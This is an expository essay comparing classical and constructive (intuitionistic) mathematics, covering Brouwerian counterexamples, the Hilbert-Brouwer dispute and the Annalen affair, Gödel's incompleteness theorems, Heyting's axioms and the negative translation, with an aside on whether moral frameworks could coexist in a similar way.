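# Classical and constructive mathematics side by side, and whether moral frameworks could coexist in the same way

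## What classical and constructive mathematicians disagree about

Classical mathematics is the ordinary mathematics of schools, universities and journals. Its logic includes the law of excluded middle, under which either P or not-P is true for any statement P. Most classical mathematicians also accept the axiom of choice, which lets them pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for choosing. Constructive mathematics does not assume excluded middle as a general law, and a constructive proof that something exists must give a way to construct it. The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer developed the best-known form, intuitionism, starting with his doctoral thesis of 1907. Intuitionism treats mathematics as mental construction. Brouwer's quarrel with the German mathematician David Hilbert turned bitter in the 1920s, but mathematicians continued to practice both kinds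 of mathematics after it ended.

Constructivists start from the demand that a proof contain a method for finding whatever it is about. They leave out excluded middle only because nobody knows how to meet that demand for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, they therefore dislike the common description of their subject as classical mathematics with excluded middle taken out.

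### An irrational power that comes out rational

A number is irrational if no fraction of whole numbers equals it, and √2 is the standard example. A short classical proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational.

Look at the number √2^√2. By excluded middle it is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2, and a^b is the rational number we wanted. If it is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2. Then

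a^b = (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 · √2) = √2² = 2,

which is rational. So a suitable pair exists in either case.

The proof is complete by classical standards, but it leaves two candidate pairs of numbers and no way to tell which one works. It starts by using excluded middle to split into two cases, without any calculation to decide between them. (√2^√2 is in fact irrational, so a = √2^√2 is the right choice, but showing this takes much more advanced mathematics than the proof uses.) Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's who sided with Brouwer for a time, complained that proofs like this "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

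The constructive proof just hands over the numbers. Take a = √2 and b = log₂9, the exponent that turns 2 into 9. Since √2 is 2 to the power ½,

a^b = 2^(½ · log₂9) = 9^½ = 3.

Both numbers are irrational. If log₂9 were a fraction p/q of positive whole numbers, then 2^p would equal 9^q, but 2^p is even and 9^q is odd. If √2 were p/q, then p² would equal 2q², which is impossible because the factor 2 occurs an even number of times in p² and an odd number of times in 2q².

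Both of these checks derive a contradiction, and constructivists accept that. "Irrational" as defined above is a negative claim, and one proves a negative claim by refuting its opposite. Some constructivists also ask for a positive gap between √2 and every fraction, which the same idea provides. If p and q are positive whole numbers, then 2q² − p² is a nonzero whole number, so its absolute value is at least 1. A line of algebra then shows that √2 and p/q differ by at least 1/(q²(√2 + p/q)).

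### What "or" and "there exists" mean

The two proofs end in the same sentence, so the disagreement has to be about what someone who asserts that sentence is entitled to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* (1997) explains, a classical mathematician who says "P or Q" commits to no more than this: P and Q cannot both be false. "There exists an x with property A" likewise comes down to the claim that it would be contradictory for every x to lack A. Constructivists read the same words more strictly. Their reading bears the names of Brouwer, his pupil Arend Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and it explains each logical word by what counts as a proof of a sentence containing it:

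- A proof of "P or Q" is either a proof of P or a proof of Q.
- A proof of "there exists an x with property A" consists of a particular x and a proof that this x has A.
- A proof of "if P then Q" is a method that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.
- A proof of "not P" is a method that turns any proof of P into an absurdity such as 0 = 1.

A constructive proof of "A and B" requires a proof of each, and a constructive proof of a "for every x" statement requires a method that works for any given x. The resulting logic is intuitionistic logic, which all the constructive schools share. Heyting published axioms for it in 1930.

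On this reading, to assert excluded middle, "P or not-P" for every statement P, is to claim that one can prove or refute any statement, and so solve every mathematical problem. Brouwer drew this conclusion in a 1908 paper, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* quotes. He wrote that the question whether excluded middle is valid is the same as whether unsolvable problems are possible, and that he knew of no proof that they are impossible.

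He accepted the law of excluded middle where someone can run through all the cases. A finite calculation can settle whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, so a constructivist can accept "it is prime or it is not" without having done the calculation. Such statements are called decidable. His objections concerned infinite collections, whose members nobody can check one at a time.

It is tempting to conclude that constructivists believe in statements that are neither true nor false. They do not, and they can prove that no such statement will turn up. Suppose someone had a refutation of "P or not-P". Then P could have no proof, since a proof of P is already a proof of "P or not-P". That establishes not-P. But a proof of not-P is also a proof of "P or not-P", and this contradicts the refutation we started from. So there can be no such refutation, which is to say

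not-not-(P or not-P).

Every step here is constructively valid. But a constructivist does not cancel the two "nots" at the end, because knowing that "P or not-P" can never be refuted doesn't show which half to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a set S that contains 0 if P holds, 1 if not-P holds, and nothing else. By the argument above, S cannot be empty, yet naming a member of S would decide P. Constructivists therefore distinguish two properties that classical mathematicians treat as equivalent. A set is non-empty if it would be contradictory for it to have no members, and inhabited if someone can exhibit a member.

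However, some constructive schools, including Brouwer's, adopt extra principles that refute the general claim that excluded middle holds for infinitely many statements at once. This is consistent with the result just proved, because a constructive refutation of "every n has property A" need not produce a particular n that lacks A.

### Searching an infinite sequence

Classical and constructive mathematicians disagree even about a small piece of excluded middle called the limited principle of omniscience. Under this principle, any infinite sequence of zeros and ones either has only zeros or contains a one.

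According to the limited principle of omniscience, every infinite sequence of zeros and ones either consists entirely of zeros or contains a one. Classical mathematicians find this too obvious to mention. For constructive mathematicians, it means that there is a procedure that takes any such sequence and, after finitely many steps, either proves that every term is zero or finds a one. Checking the terms in order will eventually find a one if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and no stage of it proves that all the terms are zero. The difficulty arises only with infinite sequences, because every term of a finite sequence can be checked.

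If "procedure" means a computer program, no such procedure exists. Any program gives a sequence whose nth term is 1 if the program has halted by step n and 0 otherwise. Applied to these sequences, the procedure would determine, for every program, whether it ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Turing's result holds in classical mathematics too, so classical mathematicians agree that the procedure does not exist, but they never meant "or" to imply that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an independent reason for caution, which is that logicians can use Kripke models, structures that represent states of knowledge growing over time, to show that the principle does not follow from constructive principles.

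Brouwer's favourite way of showing that a classical theorem lies out of constructive reach was to argue that a constructive proof of it would settle, as a by-product, some problem that nobody has settled. Mathematicians call such an argument a Brouwerian counterexample. To build one we need an open problem, and these have become harder to keep in stock. Textbooks often reach for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It will no longer do. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, and as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recounts, it passed the checks of the organisations behind Lean the next day. (Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.)

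Goldbach's conjecture is still an example of an unsolved problem. In a letter of 1742 to Leonhard Euler, Christian Goldbach suggested in effect that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker statement: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. The original conjecture remained unproved. Karazoupis (2026) still treats it as a conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint posted on 4 December, and cites a computer search that found two such primes for every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸.

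Constructive mathematicians dispute the simple classical theorem that every real number is either equal to zero or different from zero, where "different from zero" means that one can name a positive fraction smaller than the number's size. Let x be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit after the point is 0 if every even number from 4 to 2n + 2 is a sum of two primes, and 1 otherwise. Each digit can be computed by a finite check, so x is a definite number that a computer can calculate to any accuracy. By the search just mentioned, roughly its first two quintillion digits are zeros.

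Suppose we had a constructive proof that every real number is zero or different from zero, and applied it to x. The proof would have to yield one of two answers:

- x = 0. Then every digit is 0, no even number fails, and Goldbach's conjecture is true.
- x is different from zero. Then we have a positive fraction smaller than x, and so a whole number N for which x is greater than 1/2^N. If the first N digits were all zeros, x could be at most 1/2^N. So one of them is a 1, and by computing them we find an even number that is not the sum of two primes.

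Either way, we would have settled a problem that has been open since 1742 just by determining whether a number is zero. The name "counterexample" is slightly misleading, because the argument shows that a constructive proof of the theorem would establish far more than anyone knows how to prove, not that the theorem is false.

The same trick works on first-year theorems. Let a set contain the number 2, and also the number 3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Classically, any non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. For this set, the least upper bound is 3 if the conjecture is true and 2 if it is false, so even a rough calculation of it would again decide the conjecture. Constructivists prove the theorem with the added condition that one can compute the distance from the set to any given number. Classically, every non-empty set meets this condition, so a classical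 reader sees the original theorem with a redundant condition.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that x is zero and retire the example, but constructivists could build another from any open question about whether some whole number has a property that can be checked number by number. Such a proof could come soon. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians write about them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, mostly by AI. The limited principle of omniscience is doubtful even without an open problem as an example. Solving problems one after another, however fast, does not provide a single method that is sure to work on all of them, and by Turing's theorem no algorithm is such a method. The recent proofs therefore remove some of the constructivists' illustrations but do not weaken their argument.

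### Arithmetic with and without excluded middle

Logicians use formal systems to compare the two kinds of mathematics precisely, and the most useful pair concerns the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic, or PA, has axioms for zero, for the step from each number to the next, for addition and multiplication, and for induction (if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it). PA uses classical logic, while Heyting arithmetic, or HA, has the same axioms but uses intuitionistic logic. PA proves everything that HA proves.

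Classical arithmetic (PA) proves some things that constructive arithmetic (HA) does not, but fewer than one might guess, because so much of arithmetic is decidable. For example, one can always find out whether two whole numbers are equal. One difference is that PA proves that if some number has a property, then there is a least number that has it, while HA does not prove this in general. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every number from 1 up has a certain property, and 0 has it exactly when Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. Some number has the property, since 1 does. The least such number is either 0 or 1, but determining which would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

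How closely PA and HA agree depends on the logical shape of the statement, and two shapes matter most. A Π⁰₁ statement (read "pi-zero-one") has the form "every number n passes this finite check". Goldbach's conjecture is an example, because for any even number above 2 we can try every pair of smaller primes to see whether one adds up to it. Checking individual numbers could refute such a statement but never prove it.

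A Π⁰₂ statement has the form "for every n there is an m such that the pair passes a given finite check". An example is the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Here n is the starting number and m is the number of steps to reach 1. From 6, the path is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so m is 8. The statement sets no limit on m, so a billion steps without reaching 1 would not prove that a path never gets there. If the conjecture is false, following paths step by step might therefore never reveal it.

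A proof of a Π⁰₂ statement, on the proof reading, has to contain a method for computing m from n, which a classical proof need not do. We might therefore naturally expect classical mathematicians to be able to prove some Π⁰₂ statements that constructive mathematicians cannot, and whether they can is a question with an exact answer.

### How a dispute over foundations can end

A dispute can end in victory for one side. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but they abandoned that theory after the discovery of oxygen. A dispute can also end in a merger. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger argued that his wave mechanics and Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics were mathematically equivalent, and physicists now teach them as one theory. Or the parties can agree to a truce, in which each side would still like to be rid of the other but holds back because fighting would do too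 much damage. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555, between the Holy Roman Emperor and the Lutheran princes, was largely a truce. It held, more or less, until the Thirty Years' War broke out in 1618.

The remaining possibility is stable coexistence. The phrase has no agreed meaning. Here it means that rival systems last, that the adherents of each use the other's results, and that the arrangement would survive moderate changes in numbers, power or knowledge. The second condition rules out communities that ignore each other. The third rules out truces, which tend to hold only while the parties are evenly matched or unsure who would win. "Moderate" is unavoidably vague, but some limit is needed because a big enough shock would break any arrangement. Examples of moderate changes are one side losing half its members, gaining control of the money, or learning something its opponents did not expect.

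Lasting a long time is weak evidence of stability on this definition, since even the Peace of Augsburg lasted 63 years. In the mathematical case, nearly everyone practises classical mathematics, and constructivists have never been strong enough to force a truce. Either something other than a balance of power has kept constructive mathematics going, or the majority has never thought it worth suppressing.

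The same question arises about morality. A moral framework is a general way of reaching verdicts about what to do, based on its own principles. Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it produces, while Kantians ask whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle. Philosophers have defended both frameworks for more than two centuries, but both may have survived only because neither side can win the argument or has the power to end it by other means. Classical and constructive mathematicians are connected by rules for translating proofs, theorems that both accept, models of one kind of mathematics inside the other, and shared tools. It is far from clear that utilitarians and Kantians have anything equivalent. A mathematician can prove a theorem with excluded middle and later look for an algorithm, but a person who must either lie or let a friend come to harm has to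 choose one. If moral frameworks coexist now only because people lack knowledge and power, they might not continue to coexist among minds, human or artificial, that have much more of both.

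## How the dispute of the 1920s ended without a winner

Brouwer wanted mathematicians to give up every existence proof that did not construct what it claimed to exist. Hilbert wanted to keep all of classical mathematics and prove that it would never lead to a contradiction. By 1931 both had failed. Brouwer had not persuaded enough mathematicians to give up what his reform required, and the logician Kurt Gödel had proved that Hilbert's task was impossible. Hilbert did win the public fight, but by forcing Brouwer off the board of a journal.

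### What each side wanted

Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1900 that every mathematical problem can be solved, positively or negatively. Brouwer called this conviction unfounded in the last of the theses he defended with his 1907 dissertation, as Martin-Löf notes in *The Hilbert-Brouwer controversy resolved?*. At the time, he still thought the law of excluded middle correct but useless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luitzen Egbertus Jan Brouwer*, because he read "P or not-P" as "if not-P, then not-P", which holds whatever P is.

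He dropped that reading in his 1908 paper against the law. Kish Bar-On, in *Connecting the revolutionary with the conventional*, quotes Brouwer's explanation of why infinite collections cause the trouble. Mathematicians can sometimes settle a question about all the whole numbers at once, usually by induction. But nothing guarantees in advance that such an argument exists, and they learn that one does only by finding it.

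None of this made the two men enemies. From 1909 to 1913, Brouwer used classical methods to found modern topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. Hilbert recommended him for a chair in Amsterdam in 1912 and offered him one in Göttingen in 1919, which Brouwer declined. Brouwer discussed the disagreement calmly in his inaugural lecture of 1912. He said that when asked where mathematical exactness exists, an intuitionist answers "in the human intellect" and a formalist (Hilbert's side) answers "on paper". He saw eminent scholars in both camps and thought the chance of their agreeing within a finite time "practically excluded".

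Hilbert worked out his answer mostly in the 1920s. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, even when the formulas concern infinite sets, and one can check mechanically that each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Hilbert proposed to write down axioms for all of classical mathematics, including excluded middle, and then to show, by reasoning only about such lists, that no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1. He wanted this reasoning to be so elementary that Brouwer would have to accept it.

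If Hilbert had found such a consistency proof, Brouwer would have had to accept any classical proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture is a Π⁰₁ statement, which means it has the form "every number n passes this finite check". Suppose that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic proves a statement of this form. If some number failed the check, the system could also prove that it fails, by running through the check, and that would be a contradiction. So no number fails. Consistency doesn't give the same guarantee for existence claims, because a consistent system can prove that some number has a checkable property when no number has it. Brouwer replied in a 1924 paper that an incorrect theory is still incorrect if no contradiction ever stops it, just as a criminal policy is still criminal if no court can stop it.

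### Weyl's conversion and retreat

The dispute became public in September 1920, when Brouwer argued before an audience in the German town of Bad Nauheim that not every real number has a decimal expansion. His reason was much the same as the reason constructivists will not say that every number is either zero or different from zero. The first decimal digit of a number very close to 0.5 is 4 or 5, depending on which side of 0.5 the number falls.

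The dispute became bitter the next year because of Hilbert's former student Weyl, who had heard about intuitionism from Brouwer on a summer holiday in 1919. In May 1920 Weyl sent Brouwer the draft of a paper that he called a "propaganda pamphlet" to "rouse the sleepers" (Rowe, *Brouwer and Hausdorff*, 2024). In the published version of 1921, he announced a crisis in the foundations of mathematics and declared that Brouwer was the revolution.

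Brouwer liked most of Weyl's draft, but one passage alarmed him. Weyl had remarked that mathematicians need the new general concepts only to explain what mathematics means, not for the theorems themselves. Brouwer warned him that a mathematician woken by the draft would conclude that his theorems were safe and go back to sleep.

Weyl's enthusiasm lasted about five years. *Towards a new philosophical perspective on Hermann Weyl's turn to intuitionism* (Kish Bar-On, 2022) traces his changes of mind through his writings. In 1925 he wrote that mathematicians would have to follow Hilbert's way as well as Brouwer's. In 1928, responding to a lecture by Hilbert, he said that nothing separated him from Hilbert any longer in their assessment of the new situation. He gave his fullest explanation in 1949, when he wrote that Brouwer's mathematics had the greatest intuitive clarity, but that doing without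 classical logic in more advanced theories led to "an almost unbearable awkwardness". A mathematician, he wrote, had to watch most of his building dissolve into mist.

Weyl never decided that Brouwer had been wrong about excluded middle. In 1946 he admitted that uncertainty about the foundations had steered him towards fields he thought relatively safe and had drained his enthusiasm for research, and in 1953 he told an audience that he still felt drawn to constructivism. He is the best witness we have to why Brouwer's reform failed, because he agreed with Brouwer's criticism of classical mathematics but still didn't adopt the reform. Nobody forced him to abandon it, since he began to retreat before Hilbert moved against Brouwer.

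### The *Mathematische Annalen* affair

*Mathematische Annalen* was the most prestigious mathematics journal of its time, and people half-jokingly regarded it as the property of the Göttingen mathematicians. Brouwer had been an associate editor since the First World War. Constantin Carathéodory, one of the four chief editors, thought he had done more for the journal than anyone else on the board.

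After the war, international congresses excluded German mathematicians. The organisers of the Bologna congress in August 1928 let them back in, though not quite as equals. Brouwer, who was Dutch, campaigned for the Germans to stay away, but Hilbert led a large German delegation there. On 15 October Hilbert asked Albert Einstein, another of the chief editors, to agree to Brouwer's dismissal. Hilbert's reasons, printed in van Dalen's *The War of the Frogs and the Mice* (1990), were that Brouwer had insulted him and most German mathematicians in a circular about Bologna, was too hostile to foreign colleagues to be a suitable editor, and stood in the way of keeping Göttingen as the journal's base. None of these reasons concerned excluded middle, although Hilbert's short letter of dismissal did mention "the incompatibility of our views on fundamental matters".

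Einstein refused to sign. He thought Brouwer was unbalanced but saw no justification for acting against him, and he later called the affair a war of the frogs and the mice, after an ancient Greek parody. Carathéodory had not really consented either, though Hilbert claimed in his letter that he had. On 30 October Carathéodory visited Brouwer at home and begged him to give in, out of compassion for Hilbert, who was gravely ill and, Carathéodory said, could not be held responsible for his behaviour. Brouwer wrote back that he would treat Hilbert as a man of unsound mind if Mrs Hilbert and the doctor asked him to in writing. He lost much of the sympathy he had because of this reply.

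Then a professor of law advised Carathéodory that Hilbert's letter was not legally binding. The way round this was to dissolve the entire board and form a new one. The publisher, Ferdinand Springer, did so at the end of December 1928, and the new board was much smaller and did not include Brouwer. Einstein and Carathéodory declined to join it. (Some copies of Wikipedia's account put Brouwer's removal in 1920, the year of the Bad Nauheim lecture, but the letters leave no doubt about 1928.)

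Historians disagree about how much any of this had to do with the foundations of mathematics. Rowe thinks it had very little to do with them and was a struggle for control of the journal, made worse by an old rivalry between Göttingen and Berlin. Van Dalen and Remmert (2006), in *Birth and youth of Compositio Mathematica*, count at least three more or less independent causes and put the foundational dispute first. Carathéodory told Einstein at the time that Bologna looked like a pretext and that the real grounds went back almost ten years. He added that Hilbert, who expected to die soon, feared what Brouwer would do to the journal afterwards. Carathéodory's dating fits either view, because about ten years earlier Brouwer had begun to publish his reconstruction of mathematics and had also turned down the Göttingen chair. The letters do rule out the possibility that the editors weighed the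 arguments about excluded middle and decided against Brouwer.

The affair left Brouwer isolated and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentally broken. He published nothing on the foundations of intuitionism between 1933 and 1942. Nobody had refuted his argument against excluded middle, and the change of editors did not address it.

### How Gödel denied Hilbert his proof

Hilbert appeared to be winning the scientific contest too. In the late 1920s he claimed that a consistency proof for arithmetic was nearly complete, as Glasman (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*. In September 1930 Hilbert ended a speech in Königsberg with the words "We must know. We shall know." Gödel had announced the first of his two incompleteness theorems in the same city the day before. Both theorems were published in 1931.

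The theorems apply to any consistent formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. Every possible proof in PA can be given a number, so that claims about proofs become claims about whole numbers. Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement G that is equivalent to "no number is the number of a proof of G". G is a Π⁰₁ statement because, for any given number, one can check whether it is the number of such a proof.

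If PA proved G, that proof would have a number, and PA could verify that the number encodes a proof of G. PA would then prove both G and its negation. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, which makes G true. This is the first incompleteness theorem. A refinement of the argument produces a statement that PA can neither prove nor refute.

The second theorem follows because the reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to carry out inside PA. So PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, and we have just seen that a consistent PA cannot. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

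Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of set theory, which is far stronger than PA, by methods much weaker than PA. If PA cannot prove even its own consistency, then no part of PA can prove it, let alone the consistency of set theory. Gerhard Gentzen did prove PA consistent in 1936, but he used induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers, which PA cannot justify. Constructivists generally accept this induction, but it goes beyond the finite reasoning that Hilbert had promised.

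None of this made Brouwer the winner. The lack of a consistency proof does not make a system inconsistent, and classical mathematicians carried on as before. Heyting arithmetic (HA) is incomplete in the same way as PA, but this hurt the intuitionists less because they had never expected a formal system to capture all of mathematics. Heyting had written in 1930, before Gödel's announcement, that no finite set of rules fixed in advance could exhaust the possibilities of thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and calls intuitionism the only one of the three main schools of the period that Gödel's results largely strengthened.

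Van Dalen concludes in his biography of Brouwer that Hilbert won the conflict socially but lost it scientifically. Glasman wonders whether the two can be separated, since the social victory helped set theory survive the scientific defeat. The question is fair, but it may overstate the effect of the Annalen affair. If Brouwer had still been on the board in 1931, he could have loudly pointed out that Hilbert had failed by his own standard, but he could not have made intuitionistic analysis any less awkward for people like Weyl.

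### Heyting's axioms

Brouwer's pupil Heyting brought intuitionistic logic to classical mathematicians by formalizing it, which Brouwer considered sterile. In 1927 the Dutch Mathematical Association announced a prize for a formalization of Brouwer's theories. Heyting won it in 1928 and published an expanded version of his entry in 1930. He had gone through *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, kept what an intuitionist could accept, and looked for axioms from which it could be derived.

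The result was a shorter list than the classical one, and any logician could work with it without holding a view about mental constructions. One can show, for instance, that excluded middle does not follow from Heyting's axioms, using nothing but a calculation with the values 0, ½ and 1:

- "P and Q" takes the smaller of the two values, and "P or Q" takes the larger.
- "If P then Q" takes the value 1 when P's value is no greater than Q's, and otherwise takes Q's value.
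- "Not-P" takes the value 1 when P has the value 0, and otherwise takes the value 0.

Each of Heyting's axioms for "and", "or", "if" and "not" has the value 1 whatever values its parts have, and the rule of inference never leads from statements with the value 1 to one with a lower value. But if P has the value ½, then not-P has the value 0 and "P or not-P" has the value ½, so "P or not-P" can't be proved from these axioms. The table is only a calculating device, and Gödel showed in 1932 that no finite table of this kind matches intuitionistic logic exactly. But it is enough to show that "P or not-P" is unprovable here, and a classical mathematician can check every step without accepting intuitionism.

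In 1978 Heyting wrote that he had struggled all his life to make people understand Brouwer's ideas, and that his papers of 1930 had been of little help because they had drawn attention to the formal system instead.

By then Heyting had also set out a more modest aim than Brouwer's. His *Disputation* (1956) is a conversation between an intuitionist, Int, and several critics. Class, who speaks for classical mathematics, grants that the intuitionistic assumptions may be interesting but says that they have "no right to a monopoly". "Nor do we claim that", Int replies; "we are content if you admit the good right of our conception". Int then objects to Class's idea of intuitionism as one more set of assumptions to explore. He says that intuitionism studies constructive mathematical thought, and that this places it "beside, not interior to, classical mathematics", which studies some other subject,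 "whatever subject that may be".

The last phrase is pointed. Later in the conversation Int says that he does not understand the claim that classical mathematics has a clear sense, and he calls what intuitionists cut out of mathematics "noxious ornaments". So Heyting asked for a place alongside classical mathematics while doubting that its practitioners knew what they were talking about. He also admitted that intuitionism had little chance of acceptance if people judged it by its usefulness, and compared its value to that of the arts.

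### Why Heyting got a hearing

The historian Dennis Hesseling counted published reactions to intuitionism and found substantially more in the 1930s than in the 1920s. Most of those from the 1930s dealt with Heyting's logic. Kish Bar-On explains this with a distinction between the body and the image of mathematics, which the historian Leo Corry applied to the subject. The body consists of theorems, proofs, methods and open problems, while the image consists of mathematicians' views about mathematics, such as which methods are legitimate and which problems matter most. Mathematicians can also turn questions about the image into mathematics, as when they prove theorems about proofs.

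On this account, Brouwer and Weyl attacked the image of mathematics and left its classical body alone. They called many classical proofs illegitimate but found no mistakes in them, so mathematicians who did not share their philosophy had nothing to work on. Heyting agreed with Brouwer that mathematics is mental construction, but he stated the consequences of that view as axioms, which made them part of the body.

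This does not explain why Weyl did better than Brouwer. By Kish Bar-On's own description, they had nearly the same image of mathematics in 1921, yet Weyl's paper drew more reactions than Brouwer's papers ever did. Hesseling's suggestion that Weyl wrote clearly and had a gift for slogans seems sufficient. Saying that Brouwer challenged only the image of mathematics is also a stretch. From 1918 he built his theory of the real numbers on choice sequences, infinite sequences whose terms someone picks one at a time, possibly without any rule, and he proved theorems about them that are false in classical mathematics. Kish Bar-On accepts that the two bodies of mathematics conflict, and means only that Brouwer did not refute the classical one from within.

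The simpler explanation is that Brouwer's mathematics was hard and gave up too much. Weyl's testimony supports this, as does a 1924 letter by the set theorist Felix Hausdorff. Rowe reports that Hausdorff thanked a colleague for making the "oracle pronouncements" of Brouwer and Weyl understandable, but added that they still seemed like nonsense to him, and called the intuitionists mathematical Bolsheviks.

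The loss of proofs cannot fully explain how intuitionism was received, because Heyting's logic rules out the same proofs as Brouwer's and still attracted more readers. Hardly any of those readers became intuitionists. A logician could publish a paper on Heyting's axioms and use excluded middle on every page. The loss of proofs explains why so few classical mathematicians adopted intuitionism, and Kish Bar-On's distinction helps to explain why many of them studied it anyway. Tone may also have played a part, since Heyting dropped much of Brouwer's militancy, as Placek (1999) observes in *Mathematical intuitionism and intersubjectivity*. Timing may have mattered too, since mathematical logic was growing fast around 1930 and its practitioners needed problems. Hesseling's counts are not enough to separate these causes.

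### Defeat or coexistence

There is a strong case for calling this outcome a defeat, after which a few of the losers carried on. Brouwer wanted to reform mathematics and failed. Nearly all mathematicians still use excluded middle without hesitation. After the Second World War, Brouwer even lost control of *Compositio Mathematica*, the journal he had founded after his removal from the *Annalen*.

Intuitionism's survival is only weak evidence that it wasn't defeated, because a defeated school can last for generations as a circle of teachers and pupils. Intuitionism had such a circle in the Netherlands, where Brouwer taught Heyting, and Heyting taught Anne Troelstra and Dirk van Dalen. It would be better evidence if outsiders with no loyalty to the school had found a use for what it produced. We would not expect that after a plain defeat, just as chemists did not go on consulting phlogiston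 theorists.

There is some evidence that classical mathematicians drew on intuitionist ideas even in the years of the dispute. *Intuitionistic mathematics and logic* (2020) credits Brouwer with a strong influence on both Hilbert and Gödel. Brouwer said that in 1909 he had explained to Hilbert the difference between doing mathematics and studying the language in which it is written, and Hilbert's programme depends on that difference. The clearest case is from 1933, when Gödel, who never became an intuitionist, published a translation of classical arithmetic (PA) into intuitionistic arithmetic (HA). Kolmogorov had done something similar for pure logic in 1925. Gödel's translation showed that PA is consistent if HA is, which gave classical mathematicians a result about their own arithmetic, whereas a Kantian can study utilitarianism for a lifetime without using any of its conclusions.

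Brouwer's campaign to replace classical mathematics failed, as did Hilbert's attempt to secure it, but the two kinds of mathematics had begun to be useful to each other. The benefits were unequal, and the two sides described the relationship differently. Gödel concluded that intuitionistic arithmetic only appears narrower than classical arithmetic and in fact contains it, under a somewhat different interpretation. Heyting answered that for an intuitionist the interpretation is the essential thing.

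## How classical proofs are translated into constructive ones, and where this stops

Gödel's translation of 1933, which Gentzen found independently, turns every theorem of Peano arithmetic into a theorem of Heyting arithmetic. Kolmogorov thought his earlier version for pure logic had more or less settled the quarrel between Hilbert and Brouwer, but Martin-Löf calls him overoptimistic. Mathematics needs axioms about numbers and sets as well as rules of logic, and a translation that works for the logic can fail for the axioms. The translation works for the axioms of arithmetic, but for set theory it works only if one starts from intuitionistic axioms so strong that many constructivists reject them.

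### The negative translation

The negative translation turns a statement P into a statement Pᴺ by adding double negations in certain places. Selinger (1992), in *Friedman’s A-Translation*, gives these rules:

- An atomic statement, such as an equation a = b, becomes not-not-(a = b). Absurdity stays as it is.
- "P and Q" becomes "Pᴺ and Qᴺ".
- "If P then Q" becomes "if Pᴺ then Qᴺ".
- "For every x, P" becomes "for every x, Pᴺ".
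- "P or Q" becomes "not-not-(Pᴺ or Qᴺ)".
- "There exists an x with P" becomes "not-not-(there exists an x with Pᴺ)".

"Not-P" needs no rule of its own. It abbreviates "if P then absurdity", so it becomes not-Pᴺ.

Pᴺ is equivalent to P in classical logic, because double negations cancel there, but for a constructivist it is usually weaker than P. When classical mathematicians say "or" or "there exists", they claim only that the alternatives cannot all be false, and Pᴺ expresses that claim in intuitionistic terms.

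Excluded middle, "P or not-P", becomes

not-not-(Pᴺ or not-Pᴺ).

This is an intuitionistic theorem, by the same argument that shows no statement can be neither true nor false. A refutation of "Pᴺ or not-Pᴺ" would refute both Pᴺ and not-Pᴺ, which is a contradiction.

Kolmogorov's version is cruder and puts a double negation in front of every part of a statement. The difference is cosmetic, because the four translations in common use give intuitionistically equivalent results, as Gaspar (2012) points out in *Copies of classical logic in intuitionistic logic*. Each copies classical logic into the part of intuitionistic logic without "or" and "there exists". For example, the double negation of "there exists an x with A" amounts to "not every x lacks A", which contains neither phrase. Gaspar then constructs two more copies that are not equivalent to the usual one, so logic alone does not determine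 which copy to use.

To translate whole proofs, we also have to check that each step remains valid in intuitionistic logic. Classical logic is intuitionistic logic plus a rule for cancelling two "nots", so it is enough to show that "if not-not-Pᴺ then Pᴺ" is an intuitionistic theorem for every P. We first show that three "nots" always reduce to one. Suppose not-not-not-Q. If Q held, not-not-Q would hold too, which contradicts the supposition, so not-Q holds. Four "nots" therefore reduce to two, which proves the theorem for every statement that the translation has put two "nots" in front of. If the theorem holds for the parts of a statement, it also holds when they are combined using "and", "if", or "for every".

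That leaves the axioms of arithmetic. Induction for a property becomes induction for the translated property, which is again an axiom of HA. The other axioms are equations or simple combinations of equations, and HA can decide equations, so their double negations can be removed. So whenever PA proves P, HA proves Pᴺ.

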